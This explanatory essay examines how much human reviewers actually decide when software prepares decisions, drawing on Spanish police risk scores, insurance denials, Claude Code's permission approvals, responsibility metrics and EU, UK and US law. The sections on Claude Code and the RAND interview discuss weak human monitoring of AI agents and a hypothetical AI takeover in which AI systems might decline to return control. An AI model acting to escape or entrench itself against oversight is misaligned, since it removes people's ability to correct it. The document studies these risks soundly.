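The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after VioGén had scored them, and found that 55 (56 percent) had been rated low or negligible risk. These deaths don't show how well the software works overall, because about 83 percent of all active cases had one of those ratings. Cases rated higher made up only 17 percent of active cases but 44 percent of the deaths, even though those women received more protection, so the scores do seem to contain useful information. The comparison is rough because the deaths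 cover more than a decade and the active cases a single year. The ministry also objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, or involved a different partner.

The ministry says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to 15 percent of cases since 2007 and credits VioGén with reducing violence. Spain made many other changes after its 2004 law on gender violence, so the fall doesn't show how much the software contributed, let alone what the officers' review added.

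The ministry revised the system in 2025. It abolished the negligible risk level, partly because some women rated negligible were later seriously assaulted. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officers must now enter more information. These changes improve the preparation but do not change the officer's power to depart from the score.

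### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were signing refusals that software had prepared. The software, called PxDx, checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one that Cigna accepted for the treatment. If it wasn't, a company doctor could reject the claim in a batch, without opening the patient's file. According to the report, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

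That is about 100 hours of work. If the doctors had spent as long on each claim as the loan officer spends on a file, they would have needed 40,000 hours. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so on these figures the doctors' competence and authority could not have made a difference to most claims.

Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and uses simple sorting, not AI. It also said the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. That distinction is fair, but a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay the bill. Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the suit and let the rest proceed.

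In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients' families make a different claim against another insurer, UnitedHealth. They say the company replaced doctors' judgement with estimates from nH Predict, a tool its subsidiary naviHealth used to predict how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The news outlet STAT reported the same year that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the tool predicted. If so, staff had the time and access to read patients' records, but risked missing their targets whenever they used what they had learned.

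UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the families' seven claims but let the two based on their insurance contracts continue. Neither this ruling nor the one in the Cigna case decided whether the accusations were true.

The families also claim that patients won more than 90 percent of their appeals. Even if that's true, it doesn't mean that 90 percent of all refusals were wrong, because very few patients appealed and those who did probably had stronger cases. An insurer can't use the low number of appeals as evidence of accuracy either, since many patients may be too ill to appeal or not know they can.

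### Approving 97 percent of an AI agent's requests

Software agents can now ask for approval hundreds of times in a working day. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs computer code, used to ask its user's permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

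Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To test whether people were reading the requests, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests.

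Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they could not lose their own files. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 percent happened within the study, so the artificial setting can't easily explain it.

The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, including all but six of those the testers had refused. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943, raising the share stopped from 89.0 percent with the check alone to 89.6 percent. The testers might add more if the check handled the routine requests and left them only a few to read, since they did better when they had seen fewer requests.

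Users paid much more attention to plans. They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. A user knows what she wants the software to build, so she has independent information about whether a plan is right. She may know much less about whether a particular command is dangerous. A plan also comes before the work, when it is easier to change. The same person can therefore have a lot of practical power at one approval step and almost none at another in the same session.

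### The moral crumple zone

If one of those commands deletes a company's data, its managers will find that an employee clicked "approve". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person nearest to a failure in an automated system protects the system and its builders by taking the blame, despite having had little control over what happened.

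One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with little practice in such conditions. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on them. Elish doesn't deny those mistakes, but she argues that blaming the pilots draws attention away from the designers and managers who had left them with a task that people do badly, which is to watch an automatic system for hours and then take over in an emergency.

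Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, described the same pattern to The New York Times. People credit VioGén when it gets a case right, but blame the officer for not monitoring it properly when it gets one wrong. Passi and Singh see a similar risk in how companies sell AI agents. When OpenAI launched an agent in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", but users have little control over an agent if they can't follow what it is doing.

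Blame doesn't always fall on the final reviewer. In 2020, Stefany González Escarraman's family won a case against the Spanish state, which had failed to assess her danger properly and protect her. But a loan officer who has the time, the file and the authority to depart from a recommendation deserves some of the blame if she signs without looking. The complaint about blaming reviewers is fair when the reviewer lacked one of the five conditions and somebody else could have supplied it.

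The arrangement also gives the preparer less reason to improve. If the bank can blame every bad loan on the officer who signed it, the credit committee loses little when its threshold is wrong. An officer may try to avoid blame by following every recommendation, as Kentucky's judges perhaps did, but this doesn't protect her in a crumple zone, because her managers can still ask why she didn't notice the software's mistake.

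### Changing the file instead of the reviewer

Organisations often respond to poor review by telling reviewers to be more careful. They could instead change what the reviewer receives. For the bank, six possible changes have these aims and costs:

| Change | What it should give the officer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the advice | A view of her own to compare with the score | She must study every file, including the easy ones |
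| Require an active choice | A reason to stop and think | An extra step that can become a habit |
| Show a coarser score | A signal that is easier to use | She can't tell a near miss from a hopeless case |
| Show two opposed summaries | Arguments for both outcomes | Twice as much to read |
| Link each claim to the original file | A quick way to check | The bank must build the links, and she needs time to follow them |
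| Require equal paperwork for both outcomes | No extra work for departing | More writing on the files where she agrees |

Agudo recommends that people state their decision before they see the AI's. In an experiment she and colleagues published in 2024, participants judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before judging for themselves than when they saw it afterwards.

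This protection is a drawback when the advice is right. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues tested the same change with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not slow them down, but the study was small and the radiologists would have examined each X-ray anyway. An officer who now reads only the summary would need much longer to reach a provisional answer.

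In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including a delay and a requirement to answer first. These reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the most effective designs, and the people who benefited were mainly those who enjoy demanding mental work. A bank that chose software by its officers' preferences would probably reject the most effective version.

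Requiring an active choice, for example by leaving the outcome field blank, may also help. In 2017, Patel and colleagues reported on an American clinic whose software began prompting staff to accept or cancel a flu vaccination for each eligible patient. Vaccination rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to two other clinics. The prompt also reminded staff about the vaccine, and the reminder may explain more of the increase than the required choice does. Claude Code's permission requests also require an active choice, since nothing happens until the user answers, but the testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. A blank field probably helps most when the officer sees it rarely enough to think about it.

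Dreyfuss and Hoong explain how making a score coarser can improve decisions even though it removes information. Suppose an officer correctly approves applicants with a 90 percent chance of repaying, but wrongly hesitates over those with a 60 percent chance. If the screen shows only "above 50 percent" for both, she can't see the difference that led to her mistake, so she approves both.

In their experiment, specialists who saw only whether the score was above or below 50 percent were 4 points more accurate than those who saw the full score, and decided about 7 percent faster. Dividing the scores at 30 or 70 percent worked less well. Over half of the participants preferred a two-level score or no AI to the full score, and those who chose the two-level score gave up more than a third of their bonus per case to get it.

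The result may not apply to the carpenter's case, though, because these specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. An officer who has read page 31 needs to know whether the carpenter's risk is 12 percent or 60 percent, because the contracts might outweigh the first but not the second. She can't tell which it is from a score of "above 10 percent." A coarser score also gives more practical power to whoever chooses the dividing line, because the officer can no longer see which applicants are close to it.

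Showing the reviewer two summaries, one for approval and one for refusal, would address the prosecutor's advantage in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, where only one side designs the evidence. Research on whether hearing both sides improves accuracy is mixed. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read, with help from people who could. Judges who heard two people argue for opposite answers were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But these judges could follow the debate over several rounds. A pair of summaries is closer to what Parrish and colleagues tested in 2022, when they gave readers one written argument for each of two answers. The arguments did not make readers more accurate.

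The evidence is stronger for links to the original file, provided they make checking quicker. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when they made those answers easier to check. This fits the complaint of Home Office caseworkers, who saved little time because their summaries lacked references to the transcript. However, links can't show what the summary leaves out, so the officer also needs a way to search the whole file.

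The evidence for equal paperwork is mostly indirect. In a trial published by Meeker and colleagues in 2016, software asked American doctors to justify prescribing antibiotics for infections that antibiotics don't help. Their rate of unnecessary prescriptions fell by 7 percentage points more than a comparison group's. Asking for reasons for only one choice clearly discouraged it, and in this case the choice was a bad one. The bank's rule likewise discourages staff from approving applications the software has marked for refusal, some of which would be good loans.

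The bank doesn't have time to make all six changes to all 60 files, but it could make them where they matter most. If the officer spent five minutes on each of 48 clear files, she would have 20 minutes for each of the 12 closest to the cutoff. That is enough time to read the carpenter's contracts, form a view before seeing the score and phone him about his summers. But the score would still determine which files count as close. If the form's missing box for seasonal income had raised his risk score to 25 percent instead of 12, his file would count as clear and get only five minutes.

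## Measuring how much each stage decides

If the bank gave its loan officer more time for the close files, it would want to know whether she now had more influence over the outcomes. The easiest figure to collect is her override rate. *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview by the American research organisation RAND with its policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, lists three trends that could show people losing control to AI: overrides, how much time people have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles.

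### Two officers who agree with the software

Suppose two officers each agree with the bank's software on 98 percent of files. One copies the recommendation and occasionally presses the wrong button. The other decides from the file without looking at the recommendation. If she and the software are each right 99 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 98 percent of files.

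The bank could tell the two officers apart by secretly reversing the recommendation on 100 old files. The officer who copies recommendations would follow about 98 of the reversed ones, and the independent officer would follow about two.

Changes in the override rate can mislead too. Suppose the software's accuracy rises from 90 percent to 99 percent, while the independent officer still reads every file and decides exactly as before. Her override rate falls from about 11 percent to 2 percent, which looks like growing dependence on the software. A high rate doesn't prove that an officer is in control either, because the summary may have led her to reject the recommendation.

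The rate is still useful for deciding when to investigate. If it drops from 10 percent to 1 percent in the week after the bank doubles her quota, and the software hasn't changed, she has probably stopped reading.

### Change the summary, then change the officer

The most direct way to measure practical power is to change one party's input and see how the outcomes change. Suppose the bank takes 400 old loan files and writes two accurate summaries of each. One opens with the best reasons to approve and the other with the best reasons to decline. A coin toss determines which summary the officer sees, and she gets the usual 40 pages and eight minutes for each file.

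In this invented example, officers approve 80 percent of files with the favourable summary and 35 percent with the unfavourable one. Because the version each officer saw was chosen at random, the two groups of files are alike on average, so the summary caused the 45-point gap. With 200 files in each group, the margin of error is about 9 points.

Next, the bank keeps one summary for each file and assigns the officers at random. Suppose the most lenient officer approves 10 percentage points more files than the strictest. On these figures, the choice between the two summaries affects more outcomes than the choice of officer.

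With approval rates of 80 and 35 percent, the outcome could depend on the summary in 45 to 85 percent of files. The 45-point difference is a minimum because a glowing summary might make some officers suspicious and lead them to decline files they would otherwise have approved, which offsets some of the approvals it gains. Similarly, two officers could each approve 57 percent of files but choose different ones. To detect this, the bank would have to give both officers the same prepared files and count how often they disagree.

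Chance can also exaggerate the differences between officers. If ten officers with identical habits each decided 100 files, the highest and lowest approval rates would typically be about 15 points apart. With 1,000 files each, the gap would be about 5 points. A 10-point spread in a small test is therefore little evidence that the officers decide differently.

More slanted summaries would produce a larger effect, so the bank would learn most by comparing its present template with one it might adopt. The choice of officers also matters, because officers who took the same training course probably differ less from one another than officers from several banks do.

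### Tests that don't harm applicants

In a live test, a coin toss could lead a bank to refuse somebody a loan or an asylum office to send somebody back to danger. Using old files avoids this problem because the new decisions never take effect. But officers may skim if they know nothing is at stake, or read more carefully than usual if they know researchers are watching. The bank can check for this by including some files with their original summaries and comparing the new decisions on those files with the ones officers made at the time.

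Invented files let the bank test one detail at a time. It could put signed contracts on page 31 of one version and page 2 of another, and count how many officers find them in each. Invented files are usually tidier than real ones, though, so officers may find the contracts more easily than they would in practice.

The bank could also have two officers decide the same live application separately, each with a different summary. If they disagreed, a senior colleague would read all 40 pages, so an applicant whose outcome depended on the summary would get a more careful review than usual. The bank would also need to give some pairs the same summary, because officers sometimes disagree even then. If those pairs disagreed on 20 percent of files, and pairs with different summaries disagreed on 50 percent, the difference in summaries would account for the extra 30 percentage points.

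A rule change sometimes allows a comparison without an experiment, as when Kentucky's law recommended leniency for some defendants but not others.

### From 1,000 candidates to one

An experiment on a shortlist would have to change the filter and see who got the job. A simpler method is to count the candidates before and after each stage and express the reduction in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as heads or tails in a fair coin toss. Each bit halves the field, so a stage that cuts N equally likely candidates to n settles log₂(N/n) bits.

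Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software picks ten of them, and a manager hires one of the ten. If all the candidates start out equally likely to get the job, the software's choice provides log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, of the information needed to identify the person hired, and the manager's choice provides log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. By this measure, the software does two thirds of the selecting, although only the manager can hire anyone.

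In the larger hiring experiment on the platform micro1, 25,536 people applied, 287 passed the software's interview, and recruiters chose 35 finalists. By the same calculation, the first cut accounted for about 6.5 bits and the recruiters' choice for about 3.0. But two of the 6.5 bits came from applicants removing themselves, since three quarters of them didn't complete the interview.

Bits don't measure how much the differences between the remaining candidates matter. If the manager's ten finalists would all do the job equally well, her 3.3-bit choice matters a lot to them but not to the employer. If instead only one applicant in ten would do the job well and the software picks ten at random, the software still settles 6.6 bits, but any other ten would have been as good on average. If the manager can then recognise a good candidate, all the benefit to the employer comes from her 3.3 bits.

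The assumption that all applicants start out equally likely to be chosen can also be badly wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 applicants lacked a legally required licence, only 100 could have been chosen. Among those 100, the software settled 3.3 bits, the same as the manager.

### A formula for the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use bits to estimate how much a person contributes when she works with an automated system. They call this share her causal responsibility and define it as

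Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final outcome and Y is what the automated system did. H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to settle something uncertain. If approvals and refusals are equally common, the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. If 90 percent of outcomes are refusals, it is 0.47 bits, because guessing "refused" is usually right. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the system did.

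Suppose the bank's software recommends approval for half the files, and an officer follows both kinds of recommendation equally often:

| Share of recommendations she follows | Uncertainty left once we know the recommendation | Her responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 98% | 0.14 bits | 14% |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0% |

This formula improves on the override rate when one outcome is much more common than the other. If the software recommends refusing 98 percent of applicants, and an officer who never looks at its recommendations also refuses 98 percent, they could agree on about 96 percent of files by chance. Her override rate would be about 4 percent, but the formula would give her 100 percent responsibility.

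However, the formula measures only how much of the outcome the system's output leaves unexplained, not how good the person's contribution is. It gives the same score to the copier and to the independent officer who reaches the same answers by reading the files. Both score 14 percent if they agree with the software 98 percent of the time, and 0 if they always agree. An officer who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would also score 0, because the recommendation would still determine her decision. An officer who tossed a coin would score 100 percent.

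The formula's results also differ greatly from an experiment's. In the bank's hypothetical test, the version of the summary changed the approval rate by 45 percentage points, but the formula gives 84 percent when Y is that version. The 84 percent includes everything else that affected the decisions, such as differences between the applicants, so a bank shouldn't compare the two figures directly.

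Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a hypothetical weapon that identifies targets and needs a human operator's involvement before it attacks. They rate the operator and the weapon by sensitivity, which is how far apart targets and other objects appear on average, measured in standard deviations. In their example, the operator's responsibility falls below 20 percent when the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as she is. Her responsibility is higher if she and the weapon's designers weigh mistakes very differently, because she then has reason to rely less on the weapon.

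The calculation assumes that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the weapon is, and that neither changes over time. It assigns her the same responsibility whether she has to press a button to authorise an attack or to stop one. That seems unrealistic, because people so often leave a default in place.

### Students, rectangles and a simulated factory

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the formula on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors who judged factory items by the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items had longer rectangles on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green square showed whether an automated system had classified the item as defective.

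The researchers made the task easier for half of the students by reducing the overlap. Every student then judged 100 items with a system that was right 69 percent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 percent of the time. This is what each student's responsibility should have been, if they had used the system as well as possible, and what it was on average:

| Student's ability | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
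|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

Three of the predictions were fairly close. The exception was the one for low-ability students with the more accurate system, who kept nearly four times as much responsibility as they should have because they overestimated their own judgement. Their extra influence made the results worse, since they would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and following the coloured square.

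A second experiment gave 30 students of low ability two equally sensitive systems. One was set to weigh missed defects against false alarms in the same way as the students' pay-offs. The other was set to flag defects so readily that it also flagged 65 percent of the good items. The students' responsibility averaged 43 percent with the first system and 85 percent with the second, while the model predicted 12 and 73 percent. As the model predicted, the students took more control when the system was designed for priorities different from their own.

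Across the six conditions in both experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured responsibility was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is limited evidence of the formula's accuracy, because the correlation is based on only six averages and can be high even when the predictions are much too low. The formula ranked the conditions well but badly underestimated how much people would rely on themselves when the system was better than they were.

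The students also judged their own contribution fairly accurately. But unlike the Home Office's caseworkers, they had tried two systems and learned after every item whether they were right.

A bank could calculate an officer's measured responsibility from its records of recommendations and decisions. To predict that responsibility, the bank would also need to know how accurate the officer and the software are. These experiments used real behaviour, but the participants were students in a laboratory, and their task was far simpler than reading a loan file. For investigating failures, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds three measures, two of which apply to a single past interaction.

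### Counting who can decide

The formula describes a decision made by one person working with one system, but many organisations decide by committee. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their model is based on decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the decision. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

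Suppose the bank's credit committee has five members and votes by majority. Any three can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If software takes over two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. If it takes over a third, no minimal coalition is entirely human, and the software can outvote the two remaining people. The minimal coalitions still have three members each, so measuring only their size would miss the change.

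In the RAND model, people can lose influence because fewer of them take part, because AI systems gain a say, or because an AI system controls the agenda by shaping which alternatives reach them. Agenda control is the hardest of these to count. If five people vote on loan applications that software has selected for them, counting only the votes gives ten three-person coalitions that can approve a loan, all entirely human. The analyst has to count the software too, because every coalition that can get a loan approved needs it as well as any three members.

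Even this count measures only what the software could do. A filter that passes on every application gets the same count as one that stops 90 percent of them. To tell them apart, the bank would need to know how many applications the filter stops and have some idea of which of those the committee would have approved.

At the model's end point, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a human dictator or an AI system, so it matters who belongs to it. Boudreaux argues in the interview that if AI systems were in control, people might be unable to recover their influence. The systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems could be very expensive.

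To use these metrics, an organisation needs to know who can pass or block each kind of decision, and it must repeat the count over time. The work so far is mathematical. In June 2026, according to RAND, the researchers were still developing the "agency audits" that would apply it to new AI models.

### Who sees the rejected candidates?

Sometimes a diagram of the process is enough to show that no person took part in a decision. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, drew one for a Swedish municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. They based the diagram on internal documents and more than ten hours of interviews with the municipality's staff and the tool's supplier.

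The diagram shows each piece of information and the step that turns it into the next. To find out who decided to reject a candidate, the reader starts at the rejection and traces every path back to the application. Brännström and colleagues did this for three ways of using the same tool:

| Use of the tool | What staff still do | Who rejects candidates before the interview stage |
|---|---|---|
| Intake only | Score everyone who meets the mandatory requirements, then meet to choose a shortlist | Staff, apart from those the tool finds don't meet the requirements |
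| Ranking for a meeting | Meet to choose a shortlist from the AI's ranking, without scoring candidates themselves | Staff, influenced by the ranking |
| Automatic cut-off | Interview only the candidates ranked above the cut-off | The tool, without any person seeing them |

With the automatic cut-off, the hiring manager still makes the final choice and can reject anyone she interviews, but she can't hire a candidate who falls below it. The diagram shows this without any statistics, because the path to that candidate's rejection includes no human step.

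The paper is less conclusive about the meeting. The researchers expect staff to lean towards the ranking, since accepting it takes no effort and departing from it means reading each candidate's detailed scores. That is plausible, but the municipality had not started using the tool, so there were no decisions to check. The municipality could test the prediction by giving staff old applications in two different orders.

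A diagram can also leave out how people actually behave. The researchers give the example of a hiring manager who lets his friends through more easily. On paper, those friends passed the selection meeting like everyone else. In the tool, outside human evaluators scored a minority of the candidates, and recruiters couldn't tell from the results whether a score came from software or a person.

After the assessment, the municipality began recording its informal decisions, and the supplier had to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored. However, one of the three researchers co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment.

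Better records also make experiments possible. Someone hearing an appeal may want to know whether a different answer from the candidate would have changed the decision. The municipality's existing records could partly settle that, but the researchers found that the records would no longer be enough once the AI's ranking replaced the staff's own scores. If the supplier let the municipality rerun the scoring step with a changed answer, the municipality could at least find out how the score would have changed.

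If the municipality adopted the automatic cut-off, it could test the tool by interviewing a few randomly chosen candidates from below the line, without telling the interviewers which ones they were. If the interviewers rejected nearly all of them, the tool would mostly be excluding people the staff would have turned down anyway. If they did as well as the candidates from above the line, the tool would be determining who had a chance at the job without finding better people.

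## What the law counts as the decision

With the automatic cut-off, the Swedish municipality's software would reject candidates no staff member had seen, so a law on automated decisions would clearly apply. Such a law is harder to apply when software prepares a file and a person signs it. Suppose a law forbids banks from letting software refuse loans. A bank could hire an officer to click "decline" on every file the software marks for refusal. It could also buy its scores from a separate company, which never refuses anyone because it doesn't lend money. Either way, the same people would go without loans, and the bank could say that no software had refused them.

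### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

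The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and supplies the resulting scores to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed were wrong.

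SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96 percent and described its method in broad terms, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA refused to disclose what went into the score or how much each item counted, because it considered these trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

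Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On the last condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a score was too low. The Court concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

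The Court also feared a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could ask the bank for that information, but a bank generally doesn't know how an agency calculates its scores. SCHUFA would know, but it wouldn't have to tell her, because it wouldn't have made the decision. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another make the decision.

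The Court did not ban credit scores, but left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law validly authorised them. Any such law must at least let people obtain human intervention from the company responsible, give their point of view and challenge the decision. Human intervention is awkward when two companies share the work, because a SCHUFA employee can correct a score but can't grant the loan.

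The Court looked at what lenders did with the score, which comes closer to testing practical power than asking who signed the refusal does. But its evidence was how often low scores and refusals went together, and a careful bank might have refused most of the same people after reading their bank statements.

### The same score at two banks

Suppose two banks buy the carpenter's score from the same agency. One refuses everyone whose risk is above 10 percent. The other interviews those applicants and lends to four in ten of them. The agency has probably made an automated decision about the carpenter if he applies to the first bank, but probably not if he applies to the second, even though it did the same calculation.

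A Verfassungsblog article welcomes the ruling but doubts that this can work in practice. The agency must give people some of the required information before processing their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers use credit scores too. The article suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision, and points to the American Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. That law requires agencies to disclose a score and the main factors that lowered it, for a reasonable fee, whatever anyone later does with the score.

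A duty to disclose is easy to justify even for a score that a bank ignores, because it places little burden on the agency. Article 22 goes further and prohibits the decision unless an exception applies. That seems excessive for a score that changes nobody's outcome, so the American rule may be a better model for explanations than for the rest of Article 22.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on explanations of automated decisions in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that produced her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result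 might be. If the agency claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

For the carpenter, an explanation of this kind might be that his risk would have been below 10 percent if his average income had been $6,000 a year higher. He could check that figure or wait a year and apply again. He still wouldn't learn that the contracts on page 31 might have helped him, because the model never used them.

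### Preparatory tasks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Its Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including evaluating a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 6(3), however, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify for this exception by performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or performing "a preparatory task" for an assessment. The Act's preamble gives indexing files, searching them and translating documents as examples of preparatory tasks.

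The same article limits this exemption by making any listed system high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation or reliability. Without that limit, the exemption could have been very large, because nearly all the software that handles the carpenter's file prepares something. A model that gives the carpenter a 12 percent risk of missing payments is profiling him, so it is high-risk even if the officer never looks at the number. A program that only translates his tax return is not high-risk, because it does no profiling.

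The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how to apply these rules. They start from a system's intended purpose, as its provider describes it in instructions, contracts and advertising. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended too. A provider can't rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service if its advertising promotes a use the disclaimer rules out.

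The draft's section on Annex III interprets the exemption for preparatory tasks narrowly and assesses linked systems together when their joint output materially influences a decision. Suppose the bank bought one program to extract figures from bank statements, another to group them under headings and a third to sort the files into "likely" and "unlikely". The first two could each be described as doing a small preparatory task, but the bank uses them to produce the sorting.

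A provider can classify a system by its intended purpose before the first sale, which avoids the timing problem in the SCHUFA case. But buyers may rely on the system in ways its provider never described. The Act deals with this partly by transferring the provider's duties to a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose.

Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

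### When a signature takes the bank outside the rules

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxed the old restriction, so companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

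California's rules use a similar test but spell out its parts. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026), a person counts as involved only if she:

- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information
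- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

A business covered by the rules must tell people beforehand how it uses the technology, and must generally let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, though smaller ones are often exempt. California's privacy law also exempts data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so it doesn't apply to many consumer loans.

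Under both tests, the carpenter gets the safeguards for automated decisions only if the officer was not meaningfully involved. Denying him those safeguards is reasonable if she studied his file, but the bank is the first to judge her involvement, and the carpenter can't see how she spent her eight minutes. Neither test directly requires the bank to give her enough time or to protect her bonus when she disagrees with the software, although a British court could consider both when deciding whether her involvement was meaningful.

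### Colorado's wider test

In May 2026, Colorado replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software whose output "materially influences" an important decision in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and insurance. The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking, recommending or constraining. The law can therefore apply even when a person makes the decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the law has no general exception for companies whose staff review every output. It adds that most outputs will count, because a company would otherwise have little reason to use the tool.

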